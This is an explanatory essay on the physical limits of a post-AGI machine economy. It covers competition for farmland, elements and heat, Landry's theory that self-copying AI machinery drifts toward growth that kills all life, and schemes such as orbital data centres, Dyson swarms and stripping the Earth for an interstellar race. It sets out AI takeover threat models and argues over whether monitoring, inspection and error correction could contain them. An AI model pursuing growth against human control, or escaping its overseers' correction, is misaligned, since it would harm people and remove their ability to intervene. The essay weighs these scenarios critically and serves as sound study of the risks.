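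Complicated machinery could hold growth back for longer. One reader of *Part 1* thought the most advanced chips would probably be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could invest far more in them and order early. The reader doubted that money could speed up such a complex industry. The memory shortage of 2026 supports the reader's view in the short run, since manufacturers could not expand quickly even after prices quadrupled, but it is weaker evidence about an economy in which robots build the factories. Binder makes a similar point about jobs that only humans can do. If one task in 20 still needed people, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

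Another reader asked who would buy all these goods: "who is buying a car every other day?" This is a serious objection as long as people control the economy. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take a little more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach around 200 TW, and the waste heat would warm the Earth by 0.3 K. Raising living standards this far would not by itself bring the planet near its heat limit. An arms race could, because each side's needs depend on what the other side has built. Machines with open-ended goals could too, since they would not need human customers.

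Governments could also forbid or limit such growth. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and a country that started two years before its rivals would have four times their output. The summary of Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* also argues that competition makes restraint unstable. A ban would need wide agreement, but breaches would be hard to hide. Binder's solar films would have to cover an area the size of Spain to supply 20 TW, and no country could conceal that. A few countries also make most of the world's advanced chips and could refuse to sell them.

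Machines that nobody controlled might limit themselves for their own reasons. They could move heavy industry off the Earth, where its heat would no longer warm the planet and solar collectors could gather far more sunlight than they would in any desert. But they would first have to build the rockets and factories on Earth, and whether they left farmland alone in the meantime would depend on how much they would lose by waiting.

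## Forrest Landry's machine ecosystem: elements, heat, water and air

Farmland is only one thing that people and machines could both need. Bodies and machines contain many of the same elements, and each works only within certain limits of temperature, moisture and air. Forrest Landry argues that these limits differ so much that people and machines could not share a planet for long, even if the machines began with good intentions.

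### What bodies and machines contain

Oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen make up about 96% of a human body. Machines consist mostly of metals, glass and plastics. The table gives approximate shares by mass.

| Element | Human body | Earth's crust | Uses in machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 65% | 46% | glass, concrete, insulation inside chips |
| Carbon | 18% | 0.02% | plastics, steel, battery electrodes |
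| Hydrogen | 10% | 0.14% | plastics |
| Nitrogen | 3% | 0.002% | protective gas in chip factories |
| Calcium | 1.5% | 4% | cement |
| Phosphorus | 1% | 0.1% | some batteries, traces in chips |
| Iron | 0.006% | 5.6% | steel, motors |
| Copper | 0.0001% | 0.006% | wires, motors |
| Aluminium | trace | 8% | frames, power lines |
| Silicon | trace | 28% | chips, solar panels, glass |

Bodies need the first eight of these elements and machines use all ten, so the overlap is wide. But average rock contains nearly a thousand times as much iron per kilogram as a person does, and about 60 times as much copper, so it would be a better source of either metal than living things.

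Carbon is about 900 times as concentrated in the human body as in the Earth's crust, and nitrogen about 1,500 times. But machines could also get nitrogen from the air, which is three-quarters nitrogen, and carbon from limestone, which is 12% carbon. All living things together hold about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, while the air holds roughly 900 billion and rocks hold around a hundred thousand times as much as life does. Unlike limestone, wood burns, which makes it useful for smelting silicon. Smelters heat quartz with coal, charcoal and woodchips, and the carbon in these removes the oxygen from the quartz. Each kilogram of silicon takes at least 0.86 kilograms of carbon. Machines that made silicon this way would have a use for forests, although coal would work as well.

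Phosphorus may be the most serious overlap. Crops can't grow without it, nothing can replace it in DNA or bone, and farmers already depend on mined phosphate. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, a common type, contain about 0.4 kilograms of phosphorus per kilowatt-hour of storage. Enough of them to supply humanity's 20 TW for 12 hours would contain about 100 million tonnes, or three years' output from the world's mines. Enough to supply 670 TW for the same time would take about a third of known reserves. Heat released at that rate would eventually warm the Earth by 1 K. Machines could use batteries without phosphorus instead.

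### How much human bodies are worth

Yudkowsky's remark about human atoms can be tested element by element. All human bodies together weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, one part in 15 trillion of the Earth's 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. They contain about 400 tonnes of copper, as much as industry uses in eight minutes, and 24,000 tonnes of iron, as much metal as the world's steelworks produce in seven minutes. Their carbon, some 72 million tonnes, is less than people burn as fossil fuel in three days.

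The energy in human bodies is just as modest. Fat and protein give a body about 10 million joules per kilogram, so all of them together contain

4 × 10¹¹ kg × 10⁷ J/kg = 4 × 10¹⁸ J, or 4 EJ.

Humanity uses that much energy in a little over two days. Sunlight brings it to the Earth in

4 × 10¹⁸ J ÷ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W ≈ 23 seconds.

Anyone who wanted to burn the bodies would also have to dry them first, which would take about a seventh of the energy.

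The rest of the living world is a bigger store of energy. It contains 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter, most of it wood, and burning it all would release about 20,000 EJ. This one-time supply equals about 30 years of humanity's energy use, but only 32 hours of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The land that feeds people could supply far more energy than their bodies. Each person's share of the world's cropland and pasture is about 6,000 square metres. A solar farm there would generate around 60 kilowatts, so every two hours and 20 minutes it would produce as much energy as that person's body contains. A machine civilization that wanted energy would therefore have almost no reason to use people's bodies, but it would have a fairly good reason to take their farmland, and they would starve without it.

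### Landry's case for separate environments

Landry set out his argument in a long dialogue, *No People as Pets*, which other writers have summarized for a wider audience. Roman Yen's summary, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, starts from chemistry. Machine intelligence will probably run on silicon, because the factories already exist and quartz is cheap. Carbon compounds generally react between about −100 and 500°C, and silicon compounds between 500 and 3,000°C. Making machines therefore takes heat that would kill a person, though they run best in the cold. People also need oxygen and water, which make machines rust.

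Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor, makes a similar comparison in *The Control Problem*. A human body needs roughly room temperature throughout its life because it is always carrying out delicate chemical reactions. Computer hardware is more like rock, which hardly reacts at ordinary temperatures and needs the heat of magma to be reshaped. This stability lets parts from different factories run the same code in the same way.

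Ellen concludes that the needs of people and machines mostly do not overlap, and takes this as support for premise 3. A valley cannot be warm and damp for people and also cold and dry for computers. Even if people and machines needed none of the same materials, they could still need the same place in different conditions, and so compete for it.

The strength of this version of premise 3 depends on whether machines need different conditions across the whole planet or only inside equipment such as furnaces. Silicon melts at 1,414°C, yet people live near silicon smelters, because operators contain the heat to save money. Engineers usually keep chip factories at about 21°C with moderate humidity, and data centres commonly take in air at 18 to 27°C. People are comfortable in these conditions, although factories without human workers could use different ones.

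Ellen anticipates this objection. He grants that machines could control temperature and pressure locally, but he thinks they would also need "innumerable other conditions" that no control system could track. He does not say what these are, which makes the claim hard to test.

Rust is a weaker reason for conflict than it appears. Aluminium doesn't need paint as steel does, because a thin layer of its own oxide protects it. Chipmakers expose hot silicon to oxygen or steam to grow an insulating layer, and they wash chips in large amounts of very pure water. Machines could therefore compete with people for water instead of trying to get rid of it.

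Rusting machines would not use up the air's oxygen either. Most metals come from ores that already contain oxygen. If a smelter uses electricity instead of coal, it releases that oxygen, and rusting takes back no more than the smelter released. Removing the oxygen on purpose would be an enormous task, because the air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, roughly 10,000 times the weight of all the materials humanity uses in a year. Painting machines or sealing them in boxes would prevent rust with much less effort.

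Yen has a better argument about the atoms that life recycles. Fungi and bacteria break down dead plants, and new plants grow from what is left, but no organism feeds on discarded computers, so the atoms in each machine stay out of that cycle. Plastic, which hardly rots, shows that this can happen on a large scale. People have made about 8 billion tonnes of it, twice the dry mass of all animals. Machines would have good reason to recycle their own scrap, but they wouldn't need to return any phosphorus to the soil.

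### A barrier that must never fail

If people and machines need different environments, a barrier has to keep them apart. Yen argues that only the machines could build and maintain it, because people would lack the energy and materials to keep the machines out. He adds that the machines would have no reason to do so, since humans would have nothing to offer in exchange. The barrier would also have to stay perfect forever, because one machine that got through a pinhole could multiply until no living things remained.

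This last step conflicts with the earlier ones. Rabbits overran Australia because the country suited them. If machines needed furnaces, dry air and a chain of specialized factories, a single machine that reached a wet meadow would be unlikely to spread. Only a machine that could do well in human surroundings could spread from a pinhole, and it would not need a different environment. Landry's defenders could reply that machines would change the meadow to suit themselves, as people heat their houses in the Arctic. But that would take time and equipment, and people would have a chance to notice.

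The barrier also need not be perfect to last. If the chance of a fatal breach were 0.1% per century, the odds of avoiding one would fall to about even after 69,000 years. But if engineers halved the risk every century, the chance of a breach at any time in the future would be less than

0.1% + 0.05% + 0.025% + … = 0.2%.

What matters is whether the risk keeps falling fast enough. Yen offers no estimate of it.

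According to a reader of Yen's essay, the claim that machines would have no reason to maintain the barrier assumes that nobody has managed to build machines that care about people. Whether such machines can be built is an open question in AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals compatible with human interests. Someone replied in the same discussion that alignment depends on metabolism, because agents' goals tend to be compatible when they draw energy and materials from the world in similar ways and to diverge when they don't.

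Similar bodies have not had that effect in practice. Yen himself observes that humans outcompeted chimpanzees for resources despite being built almost the same way, and people with identical metabolisms fight wars. Groups with similar needs can work together to survive the cold, but they can also compete for the same food.

### Substrate needs convergence

Landry's larger theory, called substrate needs convergence, explains why machines that did care about people might stop. A substrate is the physical material that a mind runs on. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), Will Petillo breaks the theory into nine steps. He aims only to show that it is plausible and takes no position on whether it is true.

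1. No system can completely sense, predict and control the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that even a superintelligent AI cannot foresee.
3. Some of these effects will make parts of the AI act in ways that favour growth more than it intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Protecting the original goals against selection takes more control than any system can have.
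6. The parts that best secure their own survival and growth gradually replace the others.
7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Machines that sustain themselves have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore keeps expanding and in the end destroys all biological life, whatever values it started with.

Instrumental convergence depends on planning. An AI gathers hardware because it has worked out that hardware is useful. In Landry's theory, no part of the AI has to plan or wish anyone harm. The AI is a population of chips, robots and programs, and those that happen to cause more of their kind to be made become more common. Petillo compares this to cancer, in which the body's defences destroy most cells that multiply out of control, but a few escape and can kill the person even though the person doesn't want them.

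Ellen prefers the example of *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that infects rats and makes them lose their fear of cats. The cat eats the rat, and the parasite breeds in the cat. The rat is far cleverer than the parasite, but that doesn't protect it. Ellen thinks the machine case would be worse, because a part that promoted growth might help the rest of the machinery and meet no resistance. Rules that protected humans would then be the burden on the machinery, and selection would tend to remove them.

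A simple model shows what the argument requires. Suppose one part in a million is of a growth-oriented type and leaves 1% more copies per generation than ordinary parts do. Left alone, it would take about 1,400 generations to make up half the population. That is 1,400 years if machines replace their parts once a year and a little over a century if they do so monthly. Now suppose inspectors find and destroy a fraction c of the type in each generation, and call its advantage s. Its numbers compared with ordinary parts then change each generation by a factor of

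(1 + s)(1 − c).

The growth-oriented type spreads only if this is more than 1. If its advantage were 1%, catching just over 1% of it per generation would make it decline. If inspectors caught half of it, and one ordinary part in a million turned into the growth-oriented type each generation, the type would never exceed about two in every million parts.

Selection therefore does not necessarily win. Defenders of the theory reply that inspection is itself a form of selection, because it removes the types that inspectors can recognize and leaves the ones they cannot, for which c is zero. Step 5 then amounts to a claim that harmful types will keep arising that nobody recognizes until it is too late. But anything capable of killing all life on Earth would have to change the planet's air, water or temperature, and those changes are easy to measure. By the time anyone detected them, however, the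 machines responsible might be everywhere, and the AI might depend on them.

Ellen reports Landry's estimate that the process would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. Natural evolution took billions of years to produce a species that could do so much damage. Landry argues that machines would be faster because they would start with working technology, copy code almost instantly and build new parts in days or months. He adds that they would start further from their ideal conditions, so they would have more to change. These are reasons to expect speed, but no calculation derives the 500-year figure from them.

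### Is control always too weak?

Petillo says that proving step 5 is beyond the scope of his essay, and readers on both sides agreed that the argument depends on it. When one reader asked for the proof, a defender replied that it used unfamiliar language and would take patience to understand. Ellen has said elsewhere that Landry's reasoning is formal but not mathematical, and that Landry was working with Anders Sandberg, one of the proposers of the aestivation hypothesis, on a mathematical model of why such an AI could not be contained. Critics have yet to see a proof they accept, and a claim that no possible system could do something needs much stronger support than a claim that it would be difficult.

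Yen appeals to Rice's theorem, a proof in computer science that no single program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as being safe. But an AI could run only the programs it had managed to verify and reject the rest, so it would not need to judge every possible program. Yen replies that an AI with no limits on its decisions could not be held to that rule. That is true of the AI he has defined, but it does not show that every advanced AI must lack such limits.

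Chaos is another reason to doubt that control is possible. Petillo contrasts a gas, whose billions of molecules average out to a steady pressure, with three bodies orbiting one another, where a tiny measurement error grows until any forecast is useless. He suggests that if the world is more like the three bodies, even a superintelligence could not steer it reliably.

Yet engineers can control things whose distant future they cannot predict. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit around a point 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth. If left uncorrected, a small error in its path would grow about two and a half times in three weeks and eventually carry it away. Operators keep the telescope in orbit by firing its thrusters briefly every three weeks or so, which corrects each error before it grows too large.

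Ellen replies to this kind of example that the effects of an AI's parts might spread while the AI was still checking them, and that there would be far too many effects to check. Adding more parts would not help, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, while 100 can form 4,950. These replies are partly persuasive, since a telescope is much simpler than an economy. But most of those pairs never interact, and engineers can design systems to prevent such interactions.

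Large animals are also evidence against the idea that control must weaken as the number of parts grows. A blue whale has more than a thousand times as many cells as a person, and any of them could turn cancerous, yet whales do not get a thousand times as much cancer, which biologists call Peto's paradox. As one defense against cancer, elephants carry extra copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying.

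Ellen's best reply is that natural selection improved the elephant's protection against cancer because elephants without it left fewer young. A safeguard that protects people from machines doesn't help the machines survive, so selection would gradually remove it. An AI that wanted to keep people safe would itself have to maintain the safeguard for as long as people existed.

### Error correction

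One way to maintain it would be to stop errors from building up. Suppose that three computers hold the same instructions and follow the majority whenever they disagree. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²,

or three in a trillion. More copies make it smaller still. In a comment on Ellen's essay, one reader argued that a well-designed AI could use such methods to preserve its goals almost without error until the end of the universe. It would also notice the danger of drifting towards growth and choose to do something else.

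Ellen accepts that error correction works well for individual bits, but doubts that it works for a whole economy, where what counts as an error is far less obvious. For example, three computers can all produce the same instruction even though it is no longer safe because the world has changed.

Critics of Petillo's essay pointed out that people already run very complicated systems with few failures and could add spare parts and safety margins where needed. A defender replied that no amount of supervision covers every detail that might matter, and gave Boeing as an example. After two 737 Max aircraft crashed and regulators tightened their scrutiny, a panel still came off another Max in flight in January 2024 because workers had not replaced the bolts.

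The example supports both sides. The safeguards failed in a way nobody had planned for. But no one died, regulators grounded similar aircraft within a day or so, and inspectors found loose bolts on others before their panels could come off. Air travel has become much safer over the decades because its failures are survivable and frequent enough for investigators to learn from them. An AI that released something fatal to all plants would have no chance to learn from the mistake and try again.

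Another reader of Petillo's essay asked why an AI that cared about people would not foresee its own corruption and shut itself down. He compared such an AI to a villager who learns that he is turning into a werewolf and kills himself to save his neighbours. Defenders replied that the AI might find out too late. If it had already spread across the world, a shutdown order would remove the parts that obeyed and leave the rest with less competition. An AI still inside a laboratory could shut itself down much more easily.

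The AI could also limit how much its machines change. Selection depends on differences that pass from one generation to the next, and a civilization that copied a few tested designs exactly would have few such differences. It would also progress more slowly. A civilization with no competitors could tolerate that, but one with rivals might lose ground to machines that changed more freely. Landry's theory is therefore more convincing for a world of competing AI systems than for a single coordinated one, although Petillo says that it applies to both.

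### Could the two ecosystems coexist?

One objection is that the same reasoning could also suggest that humanity will destroy itself, since people cannot foresee all the effects of their actions either, and the groups that grow fastest often do the most damage. Petillo answers that people depend on the living world, so they suffer when they harm it and have a reason to stop. Machines on a different substrate would lack that reason. Ellen has similarly argued that chip factories are safe to live beside partly because they need healthy workers, and that factories run entirely by machines would lose that restraint.

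Waste heat would eventually limit machines too, but too late to help humans. The lack of an earlier limit is a serious point in favour of Landry's theory, even if step 5 is false.

Some critics expect the two kinds of life to cooperate, because different kinds of life have done so before. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells well over a billion years ago. Ellen replies that both partners were living things with much the same chemistry, and each had something to give the other. It is less clear what people could give to machines that did every job better.

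The closest precedent for one kind of life changing the planet at another's expense is the rise of oxygen, about 2.4 billion years ago. Microbes that lived on sunlight released oxygen as waste, which poisoned many of the organisms around them and transformed the air and the oceans. The older kinds of life lost most of their territory, but their descendants still live in mud, deep rock and the human gut. This history supports Landry's claim that a new chemistry can displace an old one without anyone intending it, but not his claim that the old one must vanish. But microbes can survive in places that would be no use to people.

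One critic argued that a machine civilization might keep a rule against harming the biosphere, just as many Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for thousands of years. Ellen replied that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, that cows thrive in the same conditions as people, and that Indians still get milk from them. He added that nearly every machine would have to keep the rule, because the few that broke it could go on growing. People face the same problem with crime, and the majority deals with it by restraining the few. Machines could do this too, as long as the rule-breakers did not grow faster than the others could stop them.

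Machines could also leave the Earth. Landry's account of what they need makes this more plausible, because the Moon has almost no air or water to rust them, and its shaded craters are extremely cold. Ellen compares this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. A population does not make decisions as a unit, and the machines that stayed would save the resources needed for the journey and have the Earth to themselves. His reply is strongest if leaving takes a lot of resources and the Earth is rich compared with what lies beyond it. That may be true of metals and water for a long time, but more sunlight is available in space than on the Earth.

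## Collectors around the Sun: sunlight, planets and other stars

Space holds so much sunlight and rock that machines might never need to compete with people for the Earth. The Earth's share of sunlight follows from geometry. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d from the Sun to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². With R at 6,371 kilometres and d at 149.6 million, its share is

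πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion. A civilization that collected 1% of the rest would have about 190 billion times as much power as humanity uses. The harder questions are how machines would get to that light and what their collectors would do to the Earth.

### Data centres in low orbit

On 30 January 2026, the rocket company SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million orbital data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the project as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The first model, AI1, should power 120 kilowatts of computers, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026).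 A million of them would use 0.12 TW, about twice as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. This would still be a very small step, because the Sun gives out about 3,000 trillion times as much power as the satellites would use.

SpaceX says in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that computers in orbit would have abundant solar energy and would spare land and power grids on Earth. Google gives similar reasons for its research programme, Project Suncatcher. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues report that a panel in the right orbit can receive up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one on the ground. They describe a cluster of 81 satellites, joined by lasers and all within a kilometre of its centre. The cluster would circle the Earth above the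 line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets.

Such satellites would relieve the competition for electricity, water and land that data centres cause. They would not help phone buyers, because computers in orbit need memory chips from the same factories as phones do.

Launching a kilogram into orbit currently costs $1,500 to $2,900, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, and Google thinks orbital computing could become feasible at about $200. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that at $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like SpaceX's newer Starlinks would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt it supplies. American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. This comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite and assumes that launch prices keep falling by about 20% each time the total mass launched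 doubles. To reach $200 by 2035, SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tonnes, which would take about 1,800 flights of Starship, its largest rocket.

TechSpot's figures imply that an AI1 weighs about two tonnes, so launching the full constellation of a million would take 10,000 Starship flights carrying 200 tonnes each. If satellites lasted five years, replacing them would take more than five flights a day.

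Cooling is also difficult, because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. AI1 has up to 110 square metres of radiators. If that area counts only one face and the radiators emit from both, they must average at least 40°C to shed 120 kilowatts. If it counts both faces, they must reach about 100°C, which is too hot for most chips. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave heat removal and repairs to later experiments.

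The FCC approved SpaceX's plan on 25 November 2026. The licence requires SpaceX to have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) reports. SpaceX must also submit a final debris plan before it launches anything above 600 kilometres. That condition would cover every satellite in the layout the company gave in March, since all of them would fly above 680 kilometres.

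SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised a first launch in late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites*. The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability". The warning is partly routine, because American law requires companies to list such risks. Google launched its first Suncatcher prototype on 1 October 2026 and ran a language model on it within the month. But the satellite can power only one of its four AI chips at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). Google plans to launch a linked pair of satellites in 2027.

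Low orbit has other users too. SpaceX calculates that its satellites would occupy 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, treating each orbit as a ring one kilometre thick. That assumption is reasonable while the satellites are under control, but dead satellites and fragments drift out of their rings. The debris researcher Hugh Lewis says in Daily Sabah's *SpaceX's Starmind* that a 1% failure rate could leave thousands of derelict satellites in orbit each year. The same article cites a University College London estimate that the constellation could raise launch and re-entry emissions to 70 to 150 times current levels. The FCC replied that launch emissions were outside its remit and that the harm from satellites burning up was speculative. Astronomers object to the satellites' heat as well as their light. Truthout's *The FCC Approves SpaceX’s Plan for 1 Million Space Satellites*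 (2026) quotes an American Astronomical Society statement warning that the computers' waste heat would brighten the sky in infrared and threaten sensitive instruments.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the day-night orbits to fit terawatts of computing. Humanity already uses 20 terawatts, so computing in low orbit would add only modestly to the energy used on Earth. To use much more of the Sun's light, machines would have to go much farther from Earth.

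### Dyson's proposal and the dismantling of Mercury

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for civilizations that had surrounded their stars with collectors. Such a star would be dark in visible light but bright in infrared, because the collectors would have to radiate away the heat from the energy they used. Dyson calculated that the matter in Jupiter could form a shell two or three metres thick at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. Taking Jupiter apart and spreading it out would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about 800 years. A solid shell would be unstable, and Dyson later explained that he meant a loose collection of separate objects, now called a Dyson swarm.

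In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg proposed dismantling Mercury first, because it is small, rich in metal and close to the Sun. Lifting all of its matter against the planet's gravity would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in 80 minutes, which humanity would take 2.9 billion years to use at today's rate.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, robots would begin with a square kilometre of solar collectors on Mercury, where sunlight delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. They assumed that the collectors turn a third of this into useful power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting rock off the planet, and that half the rock becomes new collectors weighing about 4 kilograms per square metre. In a year, each square metre would lift enough rock to make more than 200 others. Because energy is plentiful, the pace depends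 mostly on how long it takes to turn rock into working collectors, which they put at five years. On these assumptions, the planet would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

Waste heat makes that pace doubtful. Lifting most of Mercury in four years takes about 190 million watts for every square metre of its surface. If only 1% of that power heated the ground, the surface would reach about 2,400 K, well above the melting point of iron. Keeping the surface at 600 K would make the work take about a thousand years, unless the departing rock carried the heat away with it. That is still short compared with the billions of years for which the civilization could then use the Sun's light. The scheme also assumes robots that can do every step without people.

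### What a swarm could do to the Earth

Dismantling Mercury would take nothing that people use. The collectors could still make the Earth uninhabitable, depending on where they were.

The worst arrangement of collectors for the Earth would be a ring in the plane of its orbit. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a ring about 860,000 kilometres wide would hide the whole Sun from the Earth all year, while catching less than 1% of the Sun's light. The Earth would freeze, because the ring would radiate its heat in all directions and very little would reach the Earth. Tilting the ring would avoid most of the shading. Mercury's orbit is tilted by 7° to the Earth's, and a ring of the same width in that plane would dim the Sun for only about two weeks, twice a year.

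A swarm of collectors spread evenly in every direction around the Sun would dim it by the fraction of light the swarm caught. The Earth need not cool, because the collectors would give off the energy as heat, and the Earth would receive its share as infrared. But plants can't grow on infrared, and a complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would make noon as dark as midnight and end farming. If the collectors sent their heat away from the Earth, even a 1% loss of sunlight would cool the planet by nearly 2 K.

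Collectors outside the Earth's orbit would cast no shade on it, but they could overheat it. Suppose a complete swarm at twice the Earth's distance, where Dyson imagined his shell, were equally hot on both sides. Each square metre facing inwards would radiate L/4π(2d)², where L is the Sun's output. The infrared would reach the Earth from all sides, over its whole surface of 4πR², so the Earth would receive

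4πR² × L / 4π(2d)² = L(R/2d)².

Heat from the collectors' inner faces would add another 174,000 TW to the Earth, exactly as much as it gets from the Sun. Goldblatt's calculations suggest that an eighth of that extra heat might evaporate the oceans. Collectors with insulated inner faces that radiated heat only outwards would leave the Earth much cooler.

Machines could also keep a swarm inside the Earth's orbit without blocking the Earth's sunlight, if each collector turned edge-on while it passed between the Earth and the Sun. At Mercury's distance, about one collector in 73,000 would be in the way at any time. The swarm would lose about 30,000 times as much light as the Earth receives, because each turned collector would also let through light that wasn't heading for the Earth, but this would be only 0.0014% of the swarm's power.

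Debris from collisions near Mercury would be less of a problem for the Earth than debris in low orbit, because most large fragments would stay far away. Traffic between the planets would still need rules. These remedies work only if the machines have some reason to use them.

### Why the Earth comes first

Every factory that could build a swarm is currently on the Earth. Near Mercury, 26 million tonnes of the kind of collectors Armstrong and Sandberg describe would match humanity's entire energy use. People dig up and harvest that much material every two hours, but launching it even to low Earth orbit would take 130,000 Starship flights.

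Material for building in space is easier to launch from the Moon than from the Earth. A kilogram needs about 63 million joules to escape the Earth's gravity and only 2.8 million to escape the Moon's. Once machines had a working factory on the Moon or Mercury, they would have good reason to mine there. Their need for the Earth therefore depends on how much equipment that first factory requires. A NASA study from the early 1980s described a 100-tonne lunar factory that could copy itself in a year. A single Starship might carry that much, but the design relied on continued imports of the parts that were hardest to make, such as computer chips. If an independent factory needs its own chip industry, machines might have to expand greatly on Earth before they could leave.

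Suppose a machine economy started at 20 TW and doubled its power use every year, the cautious growth rate for robots on Earth. After 13 years it would need as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and after 44 years it would need the whole output of the Sun. For much of the first 13 years, farmland and copper would be a large part of what it could use. By year 44, the Earth's sunlight would be only one part in 2.2 billion of its supply, but people would first have to survive the years when their land mattered.

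The machines would also be weakest at the beginning, when they would depend on human workers and owners, much as SpaceX depends on other companies for chips and on the FCC for permission. The dangerous period would come when machines no longer needed people but still needed the Earth. That period would be shorter if the first factory could be small, and longer if the machines relied on the Earth's mines and chip plants for a long time.

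### The Sun as raw material

The planets together hold about 0.1% of the solar system's matter, and the Sun holds nearly all the rest. Since Lloyd's limit on computing speed rises with a computer's mass, a civilization with reversible computers might value the Sun more as material than as a source of light. Some writers on AI expect machines to take most of the Sun apart within 10,000 years. They point out that machines could later turn computers into something else, whereas nobody can recover the hydrogen that the Sun has burned.

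Hydrogen fusion could supply enough energy to take the Sun apart. Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface takes about 190 billion joules, and fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases more than 3,000 times as much. The difficulty is doing it quickly, because pulling the whole Sun apart would take as much energy as it now emits in about 30 million years, even after allowing for the heat it already contains. Finishing in 10,000 years would take 3,000 times the Sun's power. If 1% of that escaped as heat in all directions, the Earth would receive 30 times as much energy as it does now, and its surface would be hotter than an oven. A civilization that took 30 million years could keep the heat far lower, but it would eventually have to replace the Sun's light if it wanted life on Earth to continue.

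Critics reply that machines could leave the Sun alone and lose very little. A swarm of collectors too thin to notice from Earth would still supply enormous power. The machines could use it to send self-copying probes to nearby uninhabited stars and take those stars apart instead. One critic guesses that this would delay them by a few years at most.

### The race to other galaxies

A few years could matter to a civilization that wanted to reach as many galaxies as possible. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and nothing that leaves today can ever reach a galaxy more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. Measured in today's distances, that boundary moves one light-year closer every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the reachable universe lost each year is about

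3 ÷ (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 5.5 billion. If the reachable region contains 20 billion large galaxies with 100 billion stars each, every second of delay puts about 10,000 stars out of reach for good. A civilization that valued every star equally would sooner lose the whole solar system than wait a second. One that cared about the fraction it could reach would hardly notice a thousand years' delay, which would cost it less than one part in five million.

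The number of galaxies that probes could reach depends far more on their speed than on how early they leave. In "Eternity in six hours", Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and that probes at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.1 billion. Leaving a million years earlier would add only about 0.02% to the number. The faster probes need about 40 times as much energy per kilogram, but a swarm of collectors around the Sun could supply it. By the paper's estimate, about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach.

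In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that when several groups expand at once, colonists who use most of what they find to reach the next place sooner will get there first. Those who stop to enjoy their resources will find the places ahead already taken. After many rounds, the colonists at the frontier will be descendants of the hastiest ones, and they will use up almost everything for speed. Like Landry's theory, the argument relies on selection.

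But patient colonists can copy the hasty ones, travelling just as fast and turning to their real purposes only once there is nowhere left to claim. Instructions to do so would add almost nothing to a probe already carrying the plans for a whole civilization. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall 0.01 light-years behind over a journey of 10 billion light-years. The reachable universe is also finite, so tiny differences in speed have limited time to add up. Error correction would help the probes keep their original purpose. The plan still depends on great self-control and on the patient colonists' ability to defend what they have claimed.

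Such patience would do little to protect the Earth, because patient and hasty colonists would behave alike at the start, when the Earth was still the main source of factories and materials. A civilization with no rivals would lose one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable universe by waiting a year. But if two groups left the solar system at the same speed, the first to leave would arrive first everywhere, and a month's lead might be worth nearly everything. They would have a strong reason to strip the Earth for a head start, unless they could agree beforehand on how to divide the galaxies and trust each other to keep the agreement.

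## Leaving humanity the Earth: what it would cost and who would pay

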